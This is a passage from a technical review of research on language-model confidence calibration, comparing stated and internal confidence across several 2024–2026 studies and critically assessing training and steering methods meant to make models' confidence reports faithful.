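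Pooled figures make the link between stated and internal confidence look stronger than it is. When Zhang and colleagues averaged each measure for every combination of task, model and prompt, the averages correlated at 0.48, partly because tuned models tended to have higher averages on both. Among tuned models alone the correlation was about zero, and among base models it was 0.26. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs the correlation across individual questions.

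On Ruin Names, a task about humorous edits to names, the models had fairly low accuracy but a high correlation between stated and internal confidence. Zhang and colleagues suspect that confidence on this task depends on how familiar the wording looks. They also told models to base their ratings on their final-layer probabilities, but this did not significantly strengthen the correlation.

### Larger gaps on harder questions

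In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) report main results for five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each tested with several wordings of the same request. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with ten options each, the models got 16% to 29% right. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probability. When asked for their confidence as a percentage instead, every model showed gaps in the same direction.

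If a model stated its token probability exactly, its stated ECE would equal its token ECE. Llama-3.2-3B's stated ECE would then fall from 0.625 to 0.085. Gemma-3-4B's would fall only from 0.783 to 0.497, because its token probabilities are also far too high.

On four easier benchmarks, including sentiment and news-topic classification, the average difference between stated and token ECE was typically near zero or negative. The difference ranged from about −0.32 to +0.30 across individual combinations of model, task and wording, so stated confidence was clearly better calibrated in some cases. The large gap therefore applies to small models on questions they mostly get wrong.

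Some models also failed to give a usable number. With one wording, only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies on the sentiment task contained a confidence value that the software could read. Karmakar and Chatterjee's averages exclude combinations with fewer than 80% readable replies, so they cover only the settings in which asking for confidence mostly worked.

### Instruction tuning and the chat template

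Users normally use instruction-tuned models through a chat template, which marks off the user's messages from the assistant's. Either the instruction tuning or the template could cause poor calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the two effects by testing six models in three versions: the base model, the tuned model without the template, and the tuned model with it.

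On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, the average expected calibration error (ECE) of token probability was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 after tuning and 0.22 with the template added. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with tuning and by another 1.1 with the template. The increase in ECE varied between models. Tuning and template together raised it from 0.057 to 0.109 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Developers who align a tuned model's stated confidence with its token probability may therefore be using a target that earlier training has distorted. Later training that rewards only correct final answers can make the model more overconfident.

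Stated confidence was also less well calibrated after tuning, with an average ECE of 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for tuned models with the template. These figures are not comparable with the token figures, because the researchers asked for a separate percentage for each of the four options. Those percentages can all be high, whereas the token probabilities for the four options can't add up to more than 1.

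Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They kept the question and answer the same but moved the answer from the assistant's message to the user's. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the assistant's own, by an average of 16 points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal categories. The effect on stated percentages ranged from under 2 points for the largest Llama to 35 for the larger Qwen3 model.

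The change of speaker alone caused this difference, since the answer was equally right or wrong in both places. Moving answers to the user's message also lowered the ECE of stated percentages by 0.18. But three of every four answers in this test were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence on all answers would have tended to improve calibration.

### Scoring words instead of numbers

Most replies express doubt, if at all, through hedges such as "I think" or "probably" rather than numbers. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed a score for comparing such wording with internal confidence, called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG).

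They begin by dividing a response into assertions. A separate language model acts as judge and gives each assertion a decisiveness between 0 and 1, the probability that a reader would assign to it from the wording alone. They then sample 20 more answers to the same question, and the judge checks which of them contradict the assertion. Internal confidence is 1 minus the share that do. For a response $R$ with a set of assertions $\mathcal{A}$,

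$$\text{faithfulness}(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \bigl|\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)\bigr|.$$

Yona and colleagues give the example of a response that calls Barack Obama an American politician without hedging, then says he was born in 1961 but adds "I think" and "I'm not sure". In an illustration with invented figures, the judge might give the first claim a decisiveness of 1 and find no contradictions in 20 samples, for a confidence of 1. It might give the second claim a decisiveness of 0.6 and find that 5 of the 20 samples name another year, for a confidence of 0.75. The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0 and 0.15, which average 0.075, so the response has a faithfulness of 0.925. Hedging too much or too little lowers the score.

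A simple average of faithfulness over responses would favour models with high internal confidence. If a model never hedges, its average faithfulness equals its average internal confidence, so it would look faithful as long as its answers were stable. Yona and colleagues therefore sort responses into ten bins by internal confidence, average faithfulness within each bin and give every bin equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores 0.5 if its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1.

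*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) describes 0.5 as the score when decisiveness has no relation to confidence. That is true of a model that never hedges, but not in general. If a model words every answer with the same decisiveness $d$, its expected score is

$$\text{cMFG} = 1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}.$$

A score above 0.5 is not enough to show that a model's hedges follow its internal confidence. A model that put "probably" before every answer would score 0.66 if readers took the word to mean 0.8, and one that always sounded half sure would score 0.75. Neither would help users tell one answer from another.

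With an ordinary prompt, the GPT and Gemini models of 2024 scored between 0.52 and 0.57, because they didn't hedge at all. When the prompt asked for hedging, most scores stayed below 0.6, although GPT-4 reached 0.63 and Gemini Ultra 0.70 on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) still gives 0.5 to 0.7 as the typical range for leading models, and cites evidence that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, express their confidence better.

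All of these scores are below the 0.75 that a model would get by always sounding half sure. The 2024 paper's plots of decisiveness against confidence are stronger evidence that models' wording doesn't match their internal confidence. They show only a weak correlation, even for two of the best combinations of model and prompt. Models hedged on some answers that they gave consistently across repeated samples, and stated others decisively even though their sampled answers varied.

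The scoring also has practical limits. It excludes questions that a model declines to answer, which were 1% with the ordinary prompt and 10% with one of the hedging prompts. It also gives a bin with a few answers as much weight as a bin with hundreds. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a revised score that puts the same number of answers in each bin, covers only the range of confidence the model shows, and weights each bin by its width.

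### Ratings that hardly vary

The link is weak partly because many models give almost every answer the same high rating. If a model's internal confidence ranges from 0.4 to 1 but it writes "9 out of 10" every time, readers see none of that variation. Zhang and colleagues call stated confidence a "lossy channel" for this reason. In tuned models, both signals often vary little, with token probabilities close to 1 and ratings near the top of the scale.

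In a regression analysis of existing models, those with more widely spread ratings had higher correlations between stated and internal confidence, but also larger distances between the two. Wider spread can improve the ranking of answers while making the numbers less accurate. These are associations, so they don't show that forcing a model to vary its ratings would help.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) gives an extreme example. Ferdous asked Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that processes images and text, to identify dishes in original and altered versions of 100 food photographs. The alterations included blurring, compression and darkening. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, even when severe darkening cut its accuracy from 99% to 22%.

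On the unaltered photographs, the AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for token probability, but the model made only one mistake there, so both figures depend on where that one answer ranked. Strong glare is a better test because it caused about 13 errors. The AUROC there was 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 for token probability. In severe darkness, where the model made about 78 errors and users most needed a warning, token probability lost its advantage, with an AUROC of 0.62 compared with 0.68 for stated confidence and wide uncertainty around both.

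Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, 2026) intervened inside a model to find out why numerical ratings cluster at the top of the scale. They gave Qwen3-4B short stories in which the evidence either settled a question or left it open. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box and is not in the white one, so it *might* be in the blue one. When the evidence left the question open, the model still conveyed certainty in 14% of cases if it replied in words, 27% if it could say "I don't know", and 80% if it gave a rating from 1 to 5.

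Mazzaccara and colleagues then looked for features, recurring patterns in Qwen3-4B's activations, that made the model more likely to use words such as "might". On stories the model had handled correctly, suppressing the 20 most influential of these features cut its expressions of uncertainty from 99% to zero. Suppressing the 20 main features for certainty left its certain answers unchanged. They conclude that the model uses confident wording by default and hedges only when a small group of features overrides that default.

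Amplifying the uncertainty features corrected about 94% of 34 overconfident verbal replies. At three times their normal strength, the features also turned 30 of 82 wrongly committed answers into "I don't know". The same amplification lowered only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings below 5, because the model already gave a rating of 5 an average probability of 0.95. The experiment covers one small model with its extended reasoning switched off, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models.

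### A confidence signal stored after the answer

A model might work out its confidence rating from scratch when asked for it, or it might retrieve a signal it computed while processing its answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, a model from their employer, Google DeepMind. They used trivia questions and told the model to give its confidence without writing out any reasoning.

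The prompt contained, in order, the question, the model's own answer, a line break, a request to rate confidence and a final colon. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows. If those activations encode confidence, the model must have computed it before reaching the request.

The researchers calculated the difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding this difference at the line break raised stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered stated confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. The same change also worked at the final colon, but only in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token just after the line break.

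In another test, replacing the activations for the answer with averages from other questions pushed the confidence ratings to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of the lost confidence. When nothing else was changed, replacing the activations at the line break with averages partly disrupted the ratings.

The activations at the line break could still have encoded the content of the answer rather than confidence in it. To check, the researchers copied these activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, without changing either question's text. Stated confidence fell, and copying in the other direction raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence did not produce these shifts, so the activations encode at least some confidence information that transfers between questions.

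Finally, Kumaran and colleagues blocked information from reaching the final colon by different routes. When the colon could no longer draw directly on the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control test. With a shorter prompt, cutting the colon off from the line break changed about 21% of ratings. The same cut had no effect with the original prompt, possibly because information could still reach the colon through more than a hundred tokens of instructions. The researchers think that, in these settings, the model produces its stated confidence mainly, but not necessarily only, by retrieving a stored signal.

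The stored signal is more than token probability. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Interventions at the position that produces the answer's first token did not affect confidence. The researchers found similar evidence of a stored signal in Qwen 2.5 7B, on mathematics and exam questions, and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

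These experiments support the idea that a model has a confidence signal before anyone asks for it. They also complicate the choice of a training target, because teaching Gemma to state its token probability would replace much of the signal it now uses with a different one. Average token probability is slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71 for stated confidence.

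### Components that inflate confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the parts of a network that raise stated confidence when an answer is wrong. They asked Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they made a second version of the conversation with the correct answer in its place. They measured how much higher the network's token scores were for six high ratings than for six low ones, before the scores were converted to probabilities.

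Zhao and colleagues limited their search to cases in which the network's preference for high confidence ratings was much stronger after its own wrong answer than after an inserted correct answer. They then estimated how much each connection between the network's components contributed to this preference.

A small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for much of the models' preference for high confidence ratings. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of that preference in four tests. Within each model, the top components were largely the same across datasets. They overlapped little with the components involved in retrieving the answer, sharing only about three of the top ten on one dataset. This small overlap fits the finding that accuracy and stated confidence lie along almost perpendicular directions in a model's activations.

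These components seem to raise confidence in whatever the model originally answered, whether or not it is true. In a control experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's answers with other answers. For example, when the model wrongly gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", they replaced this with the correct "politician", the equivalent "political leader", the plausible but wrong "priest" and the absurd "board game". Across many questions, all four kinds of replacement reduced the preference for high ratings by similar amounts, between 7.7 and 8.7 on the researchers' scale.

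The result applies only to a selected group of errors. In other cases, inserting the correct answer increased the preference for high ratings. A different group of components caused this increase, and its top ten included none of the first group's top ten. Some parts of the network may therefore respond to correctness, even though the main components that inflate stated confidence do not.

Weakening the ten main components improved calibration over whole datasets, including questions not used in the search. On PopQA, subtracting part of the overconfidence signal lowered Qwen's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111, and replacing the components' activations with averages lowered Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.018. The gains on MMLU were smaller, with Qwen's ECE falling from 0.281 to 0.188 at best.

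ECE can fall without the ratings getting better at identifying errors. For Llama on PopQA, a gentler intervention gave a higher ECE than full replacement (0.063 against 0.018) but a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161). Since the answers were the same, full replacement had probably removed useful differences between ratings along with the inflation. A standard two-parameter rescaling of the original ratings, fitted on graded answers, reached an ECE of 0.008 without changing the network. The interventions are good evidence that these components cause overconfidence, but they don't show that the model has a better estimate internally.

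Kumaran's and Zhao's results are compatible, because a model could store a partly informative estimate after its answer while other components push the final rating upwards. Zhao and colleagues describe the inflating components as part of a larger system they have not mapped.

### When token probability is the poorer guide

A weak correlation between stated confidence and token probability doesn't show which of them is wrong. Zhang and colleagues compare stated confidence with token probability as a second signal, not as the model's true uncertainty. Two imperfect predictors of correctness can be weakly correlated because each contains information that the other lacks. Kumaran's results suggest that this may be partly true of stated confidence.

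Expected calibration error (ECE) also depends heavily on how token probability is defined. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared the raw probability of an answer letter with the same probability divided by the total for all valid letters. The resulting ECEs differed by 0.149 on average. The largest difference was for Mistral-7B on a sentiment task, where ECE was 0.891 with the raw probability and 0.066 with the rescaled one. When a prompt invites reasoning, the model may put most of its probability on opening words such as "The" or "Let", leaving little for any answer letter. Training on the raw probability in that case would teach the model to report almost no confidence in answers that were usually right.

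Agreement between samples avoids this problem, but whether a model seems faithful could depend on which measure of internal confidence is used. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports that other uncertainty measures aligned poorly with decisiveness in preliminary experiments, so its main tests use agreement between samples.

Internal confidence isn't consistently a better guide to correctness than stated confidence, either. It was much better on MMLU-Pro but only slightly better for Gemma on trivia, and Tian and colleagues found that ChatGPT's stated percentages were better calibrated than the agreement between its samples. In their 2026 essay, Yona and colleagues put the AUROC of published confidence signals at about 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. A model that reported such a signal perfectly would still give many wrong answers higher confidence than right ones.

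Before training, developers can check whether alignment is likely to help by comparing the AUROC of the chosen internal signal and of stated confidence on the same graded answers. If the internal signal has the higher AUROC, it is worth reporting even when its numbers are too high, because rescaling can correct them afterwards. If its AUROC is lower, training the model to state it would make stated confidence a worse guide to which answers to trust.

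## Training stated confidence to match internal confidence

The simplest way to align a model's confidence is to take its own replies, replace the confidence it stated with its internal confidence, and train it to prefer the edited replies. *Direct Confidence Alignment* tested this on three open models, using internal confidence as the target without checking whether it predicted correctness well.

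### Overwriting the number

The prompt asked for a best guess, as a letter only, and the probability from 0% to 100% that the guess was right. Zhang and colleagues took the stated confidence from the reply and the internal confidence from the probability of the answer letter. They then made two versions of the reply, one with each confidence. If a model answers B with 95% confidence and its probability for "B" is 0.64, the version with 64% becomes the preferred response and the version with 95% becomes the rejected one. Both versions answer B, whether or not B is right.

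Each model learned from 9,348 pairs built from its own replies. Half the questions came from MMLU and half from CosmosQA, a test of reading between the lines in everyday stories. The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model favour the preferred response in each pair. Let $a$ be the answer, $s_w$ the preferred number and $s_l$ the rejected one. With $\pi_\theta$ as the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as a frozen copy of the original, DPO works on the quantity

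$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a, s_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a, s_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a, s_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a, s_l \mid x)},$$

which grows as training favours the preferred copy over the rejected one. Standard DPO keeps pushing $h$ up. Zhang and colleagues used a variant called IPO, which aims for a fixed positive value and so reduces overfitting.

The probability of a whole reply is the probability of the answer times the probability of the number given that answer. Because both copies contain the same answer, its probability cancels:

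$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid x, a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w \mid x, a)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid x, a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l \mid x, a)}.$$

Some software averages over tokens, in which case the answer's contribution cancels only if both copies have the same length. When it cancels, the training does not directly push the model to change its answers. They can still change, because the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence number.

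### Alignment and accuracy in three models

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on 4,379 questions. Some were new questions from CosmosQA and MMLU. The rest came from OpenBookQA, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Neither of these two datasets was used in training. They measured alignment with the rank correlation between stated and internal confidence, the mean gap between the two, and the standard deviation of the gap. A fourth measure, the standard error of the gap, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, so it adds no information about the model.

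| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, average | 0.34 → 0.42 | 0.28 → 0.23 | 0.19 → 0.13 |
| Mean gap in points, average | 9.91 → 5.03 | 38.67 → 44.03 | 22.96 → 48.93 |
| Accuracy on OpenBookQA | 86.06% → 86.21% | 47.14% → 64.00% | 59.00% → 58.23% |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | 59.68% → 60.85% | 29.71% → 37.75% | 32.84% → 20.98% |
| Accuracy on CosmosQA | 79.63% → 80.01% | 66.43% → 73.55% | 60.48% → 54.02% |
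| Accuracy on MMLU | 72.41% → 72.05% | 39.92% → 49.77% | 55.91% → 48.85% |

(The four gaps reported for Llama after training average 44.53, not 44.03, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

Alignment improved only for Gemma, whose accuracy changed by about a point or less. Llama's average gap between stated and internal confidence widened by about 5 points, while its accuracy rose by 7 to 17 points. Mistral's gap more than doubled, and its accuracy fell on every dataset, including by 12 points on TruthfulQA. Accuracy changed most in the two models whose alignment worsened, so better alignment can't explain those changes.

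Zhang and colleagues suggest that wrong answers in the training pairs may have lowered accuracy. This seems unlikely to be the main reason, because the answer cancels out of the loss, or nearly does. Llama also answered fewer MMLU questions correctly than Mistral before training (40% against 56%), so its pairs probably contained more wrong answers, yet its accuracy rose.

Llama may have gained some of its 17 points on OpenBookQA by following the reply format better. Fewer than 5% of replies in any experiment lacked a readable confidence. If unreadable answers were equally rare, fixing all of them would explain at most 5 of those points. The training may also have changed a subtler habit, such as favouring certain answer letters.

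Another possibility is that Llama's answers became less random. Its internal confidence was mostly between 25% and 50% before training and mostly between 50% and 100% afterwards. If the software drew answers at random according to their probabilities, a model that gave more weight to its most probable answers would usually score better even if it had learned nothing new. Zhang and colleagues don't give the sampling temperature, so it is hard to judge whether this happened. This explanation also can't account for Mistral, whose internal confidence rose while its accuracy fell.

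To separate these explanations, it would help to train a version with the preferred numbers shuffled among the questions, use several random seeds and count the answers that flipped. Zhang and colleagues report one seed and neither of the other checks. They also don't report ECE or AUROC against the right answers, so their results don't show whether any of the three models' stated confidence became a better indicator of whether its answers were right.

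### Where the trained numbers went

After training, Mistral's stated confidence was between 40% and 50% on most questions, and Llama's shifted to between 0% and 50%. Both models had become underconfident relative to their token probabilities.

Part of the problem for Llama may be that its internal confidence changed during training. The training pairs were based on its internal confidence before training, and the confidence it states after training is closer to that earlier range than to the new one. Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence after training only with internal confidence after training.

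Another possible explanation is DPO itself, which rewards raising the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, even if both fall. Suppose the target is "64%", and training cuts the model's probability of writing it from 0.01 to 0.005 and its probability of writing "95%" from 0.8 to 0.1. Then $h$ is $\ln(0.005/0.01) - \ln(0.1/0.8)$, or about 1.4, which counts as progress even though the model has become less likely to write the target. The lost probability has gone to other numbers, such as 50%. This would fit Mistral's cluster at 40% to 50%, though nobody has tested it there.

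Zhang and colleagues warn that part of Gemma's improvement may be a collapse towards high values. Before training, its stated and internal confidence were both heavily concentrated between 90% and 100%, so most of the preferred numbers were in that range too. Such a collapse can easily produce a small gap. If a model's internal confidence is 98% on nine questions and 60% on a tenth, writing "98%" every time gives a mean gap of 3.8 points, which is smaller than Gemma's 5.03.

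A collapse to a single number can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always writes the same number has no rank correlation, and Gemma's rose on all four datasets, by 0.06 to 0.10. The improvement is real but modest, and it was found in one model. The fairest test would compare Gemma's gap with the smallest gap it could get by always writing the same number, but the study doesn't report that figure.

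Closer alignment also didn't make Gemma's stated confidence match its accuracy. It answered 61% of TruthfulQA questions correctly, so if it still stated 90% confidence or more on most of them, it was overconfident by about 30 points. Mistral's failed alignment may have left it better calibrated on some benchmarks, because it mostly stated 40% to 50% confidence and its accuracy on MMLU was 49%.

### The same training with the old numbers left in

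*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar overwriting method and included the kind of control that Direct Confidence Alignment lacks. The researchers worked mainly with Qwen3-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They sampled 20 replies to each question in a set from TriviaQA and replaced the confidence in each reply with a new number, both in the final answer and wherever it appeared in the reasoning. A second language model discarded replies whose tone clashed with the new number, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35%. The researchers then used ordinary fine-tuning, without preference pairs, to train a model on the remaining replies.

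The researchers tried several sources for the confidence number that replaced the original in each training reply. One was the share of sampled answers that agreed, which needs no answer key. Another was a probe, trained on graded answers and applied to the model's activations just before the answer. As a control, they trained the model on replies that kept their original numbers. Each table cell gives the result on TriviaQA, then the average over three other sets of factual questions.

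| Confidence in the training replies | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.9%, 25.8% | 0.178, 0.542 | 0.825, 0.715 |
| Original numbers | 74.7%, 28.1% | 0.159, 0.522 | 0.814, 0.723 |
| Share of agreeing samples | 74.8%, 28.1% | 0.063, 0.236 | 0.876, 0.753 |
| Probe's estimate | 74.9%, 27.9% | 0.024, 0.113 | 0.928, 0.783 |

Accuracy rose by about two points whichever confidence numbers the training replies contained, so the new numbers didn't cause the rise. Xi and colleagues attribute it to training the base version of Qwen3-14B on replies written by its reasoning version. When they started from the reasoning version instead and used the probe's estimates, accuracy stayed at 72.9% on TriviaQA and 25.8% elsewhere, while ECE still fell to 0.031 and 0.135. With a second model, Ministral-3-8B, the same procedure lowered accuracy slightly, from 66.4% to 64.4% on TriviaQA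 and from 21.3% to 20.6% elsewhere.

Unlike the control, the other versions were also trained with extra weight on the confidence figure, but this matters little. Without the extra weight, the probe version's ECE on the other datasets was 0.129 instead of 0.113, still far below the control's 0.522.

This is the best evidence in these studies that training can change a model's reported confidence almost independently of its answers. The version trained on agreement between samples comes closest to confidence alignment in the strict sense, and it lowered ECE and raised AUROC. Its AUROC gain over the control was 0.062 on TriviaQA and 0.030 on the other datasets. Training on the probe's estimates, which draw on an answer key, improved both measures more.

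Token probability can be a bad target. In the original Qwen3-14B, the average probability of the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.636 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.825 for the confidence the model already stated.

### Distilling repeated samples on Gemma 3 4B

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (April 2026) is a rare pre-registered study in this field. The researcher filed the plan and the rules for success or failure before measuring the model. He or she aimed to train Gemma 3 4B to state in a single reply the confidence that would otherwise have to be estimated from ten samples.

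The model answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times, and the researcher counted the right answers. The training target was 5% if none were right, 15% if one was, and so on up to 95% for ten. Because the count relies on an answer key, the experiment trains partly towards correctness, not purely towards self-consistency as the study's title suggests. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is perfectly consistent, but its target is 5%.

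That also affects one of the study's headline comparisons. The study reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample count and treats the count as the signal that training compresses. But a count of right answers predicts whether an answer is right almost by definition, and nobody could compute it for a question whose answers hadn't been marked. The study divides 0.774 by 0.999 to conclude that training recovers about 77.5% of the discrimination. Since chance is 0.5, it would be fairer to subtract 0.5 from both numbers first, which gives 0.274 / 0.499, or 55%.

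Before training, Gemma got 57.2% of 1,000 held-out trivia questions right. It gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them, and its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.554). The registered plan was to keep only the training questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. This left 1,107 questions, most with a target confidence of 95%. With almost no examples of low confidence, the model could fit the data by writing "95%" every time.

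AUROC fell to 0.509, the share of near-maximum ratings rose to 98.4%, and accuracy fell to 49.6%. Under the registered rules, these results meant the project should stop.

The researcher then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, including 893 whose most common answer was wrong. AUROC rose to 0.774, whereas training with the targets shuffled among the questions left it at chance. The model now stated almost only two values. It stated 5% on 494 questions and got 22.3% of them right, and it stated 95% on 498 and got 77.1% right. The two values help separate right answers from wrong ones, but each is 17 to 18 points too extreme. The targets were also mostly at the extremes, because the model had got either all or none of its ten samples right on 84.6% of the training questions.

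Accuracy on trivia was 49.7%, so the rescue did not reduce the loss of about 7.5 points. Gemma lost as much accuracy after training only on questions whose most common answer was right as it did when training also included 893 questions whose most common answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues attributed their own accuracy losses to training on false answers, but a more likely cause here is something the two runs shared, such as the learning rate or the short reply format. The study gives no trivia accuracy for the shuffled version, which would have shown whether the confidence targets contributed to the loss.

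On MMLU, accuracy appeared to rise from 54.2% to 77.4% after training, although the model had trained only on trivia. The format of its replies also changed, from "Answer: C" to a lower-case letter followed by the text of the option, and the researcher used a different parser for each format. The reported figures match the share of readable replies that were correct, which was 364 of 470 for the 77.4% figure. If the 28 unreadable replies are counted as wrong, that figure falls to 73.1%.

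A gain of 19 points is still large. The study attributes it to the confidence targets, because the version with shuffled targets scored 56.1%, close to the untrained model. But only 66 of that version's replies were readable, and 37 of those were right, so it is a poor control for a gain that may come largely from format. The study lists format as one of three possible explanations. The others are that the model became less likely to commit early to wrong answers, and that it learned to link high confidence with right ones.

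The rescue was also an unplanned change, tried on one model with one random seed. It shows that a small model can learn to sort its trivia answers in a single reply, though its accuracy drops noticeably. Anyone repeating the work could remove much of the ambiguity by training the model to reproduce its original answer word for word and then state its confidence, as proposed in the study.

### Hedges that follow the model's own samples

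In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) designed their training data to protect the model's answers. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, teaches a model to hedge in words and uses no correctness labels.

The researchers sampled ten replies to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA. For each reply, they calculated the share of the other nine that did not contradict it, and used that share to choose a phrase expressing confidence. For example, a share between 0.4 and 0.55 became "possible", and one between 0.7 and 0.8 became "quite likely". The phrases and their ranges come from research on how people interpret such words. In one version, a language model worked the phrase into the reply. In another, the researchers added a short sentence at the end, such as "It is likely."

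Suppose a model names director A in five of ten samples, B in three, and C and D once each. Each reply naming A agrees with four of the other nine, a share of 0.44, so A is labelled "possible". B's share is 0.22, so it is labelled "unlikely". C and D match no other sample and are labelled "impossible". The training set contains all ten replies, so the names keep their 5:3:1:1 ratio. A model that learned this data perfectly would give each answer as often as before and change only the wording around it. The Gemma study trained only on the most common answer, so its data did not preserve these frequencies.

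The method came close to that ideal in practice. Eikema and colleagues drew 20 replies from each model, grouped them by meaning and compared how often each answer came up. For OLMo2 13B, the trained model's answers differed from the original's only slightly more than two sets of samples from the original differed from each other. Adding the hedge at the end changed the answers less than rewording the prompt did.

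Accuracy for OLMo2 13B fell a little on each dataset:

| | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary prompt | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Original model, told to express uncertainty | 24.9% | 48.0% | 69.2% |
| Trained, hedge within the sentence | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
| Trained, hedge at the end | 23.1% | 41.1% | 64.9% |

Accuracy is 0.4 to 3.6 points lower than with the ordinary prompt. Each set has about 930 questions, so the smaller losses could easily be due to chance. Compared with the prompt that asks for uncertainty, the losses reach almost 7 points on Natural Questions. That comparison may overstate the loss, because the grading accepted any reply that contained a reference answer, and a hedging reply that mentions several candidates has more chances to match.

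Putting the hedge before the answer could change which answer the model gives. If the model always picks the most probable next token, it may begin with "It is impossible that" because many unlikely answers have a higher combined probability than the one "possible" answer. It then has to name one of the unlikely answers. However, accuracy on Natural Questions and TriviaQA fell by similar amounts whether the hedge came first or last, so word order isn't the main cause of the losses on those datasets.

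On PopQA, the faithfulness score (cMFG) of OLMo2 13B rose from 0.52 to 0.78 with hedges inside the sentence and to 0.73 with hedges at the end. It rose by similar amounts on the two datasets not used in training. Tülu 3 8B reached 0.71 and 0.59. These scores are less impressive given that a model would get 0.75 by always sounding half sure.

Eikema and colleagues also trained OLMo2 13B to predict its agreement rate directly as a number. This variant had the highest score on PopQA, 0.81, but about 98% of its predictions were between 0.1 and 0.7, although the agreement rate itself can reach 1. The score evidently rewards predictions away from the extremes. The verbal hedges varied much more, which suggests that the model learned something about individual answers, but we can't tell from the score alone how much.

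The hedges can also read strangely. When the hedge was placed inside the answer sentence, OLMo2 13B described its own answer as "impossible" or "almost impossible" on 54% of PopQA questions. One sampled reply to the question of who directed *Two of Us* was that it was almost impossible that Roger Michell had. This wording accurately reflects how rarely the model gives that answer, but a reader could easily take it as a fact about Michell.

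Eikema and colleagues accept that their method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong, since a mistake that appears in every sample is labelled "certain" in the training data. Their evaluation covers faithfulness, accuracy and changes in the answers, so it doesn't show whether firmly worded answers were right more often than heavily hedged ones.

### Steering the number instead of training the model

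*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (March 2026) changes the model's activations, not its weights, while the model writes a confidence rating. The researchers first trained a linear probe on activations recorded before the model began its answer. They trained it to predict the share of 50 attempts at the question that were right, so this method also needs an answer key. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with accuracy when the researchers grouped questions by difficulty.

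To find a direction that controls stated confidence, they asked each question with eleven different instructions, ranging from "extremely uncertain" to no instruction at all. They averaged the activations when the model stated more than 75% and subtracted the average when it stated less than 25%. Comparing replies to the same question removed differences in topic and difficulty. Averaging the result over all questions gave a vector $\hat v$, which they added to the activations $h_t$ at one layer:

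$$\tilde h_t = h_t + \alpha \hat v.$$

Confidence rises and falls with the steering strength $\alpha$. On competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, Mistral-7B's average confidence was 23.1% at $\alpha = -0.75$, 64.7% without steering and 99.0% at $\alpha = 0.75$. A steering vector made from mathematics problems also shifted confidence on trivia and exam questions, though only weakly in Qwen.

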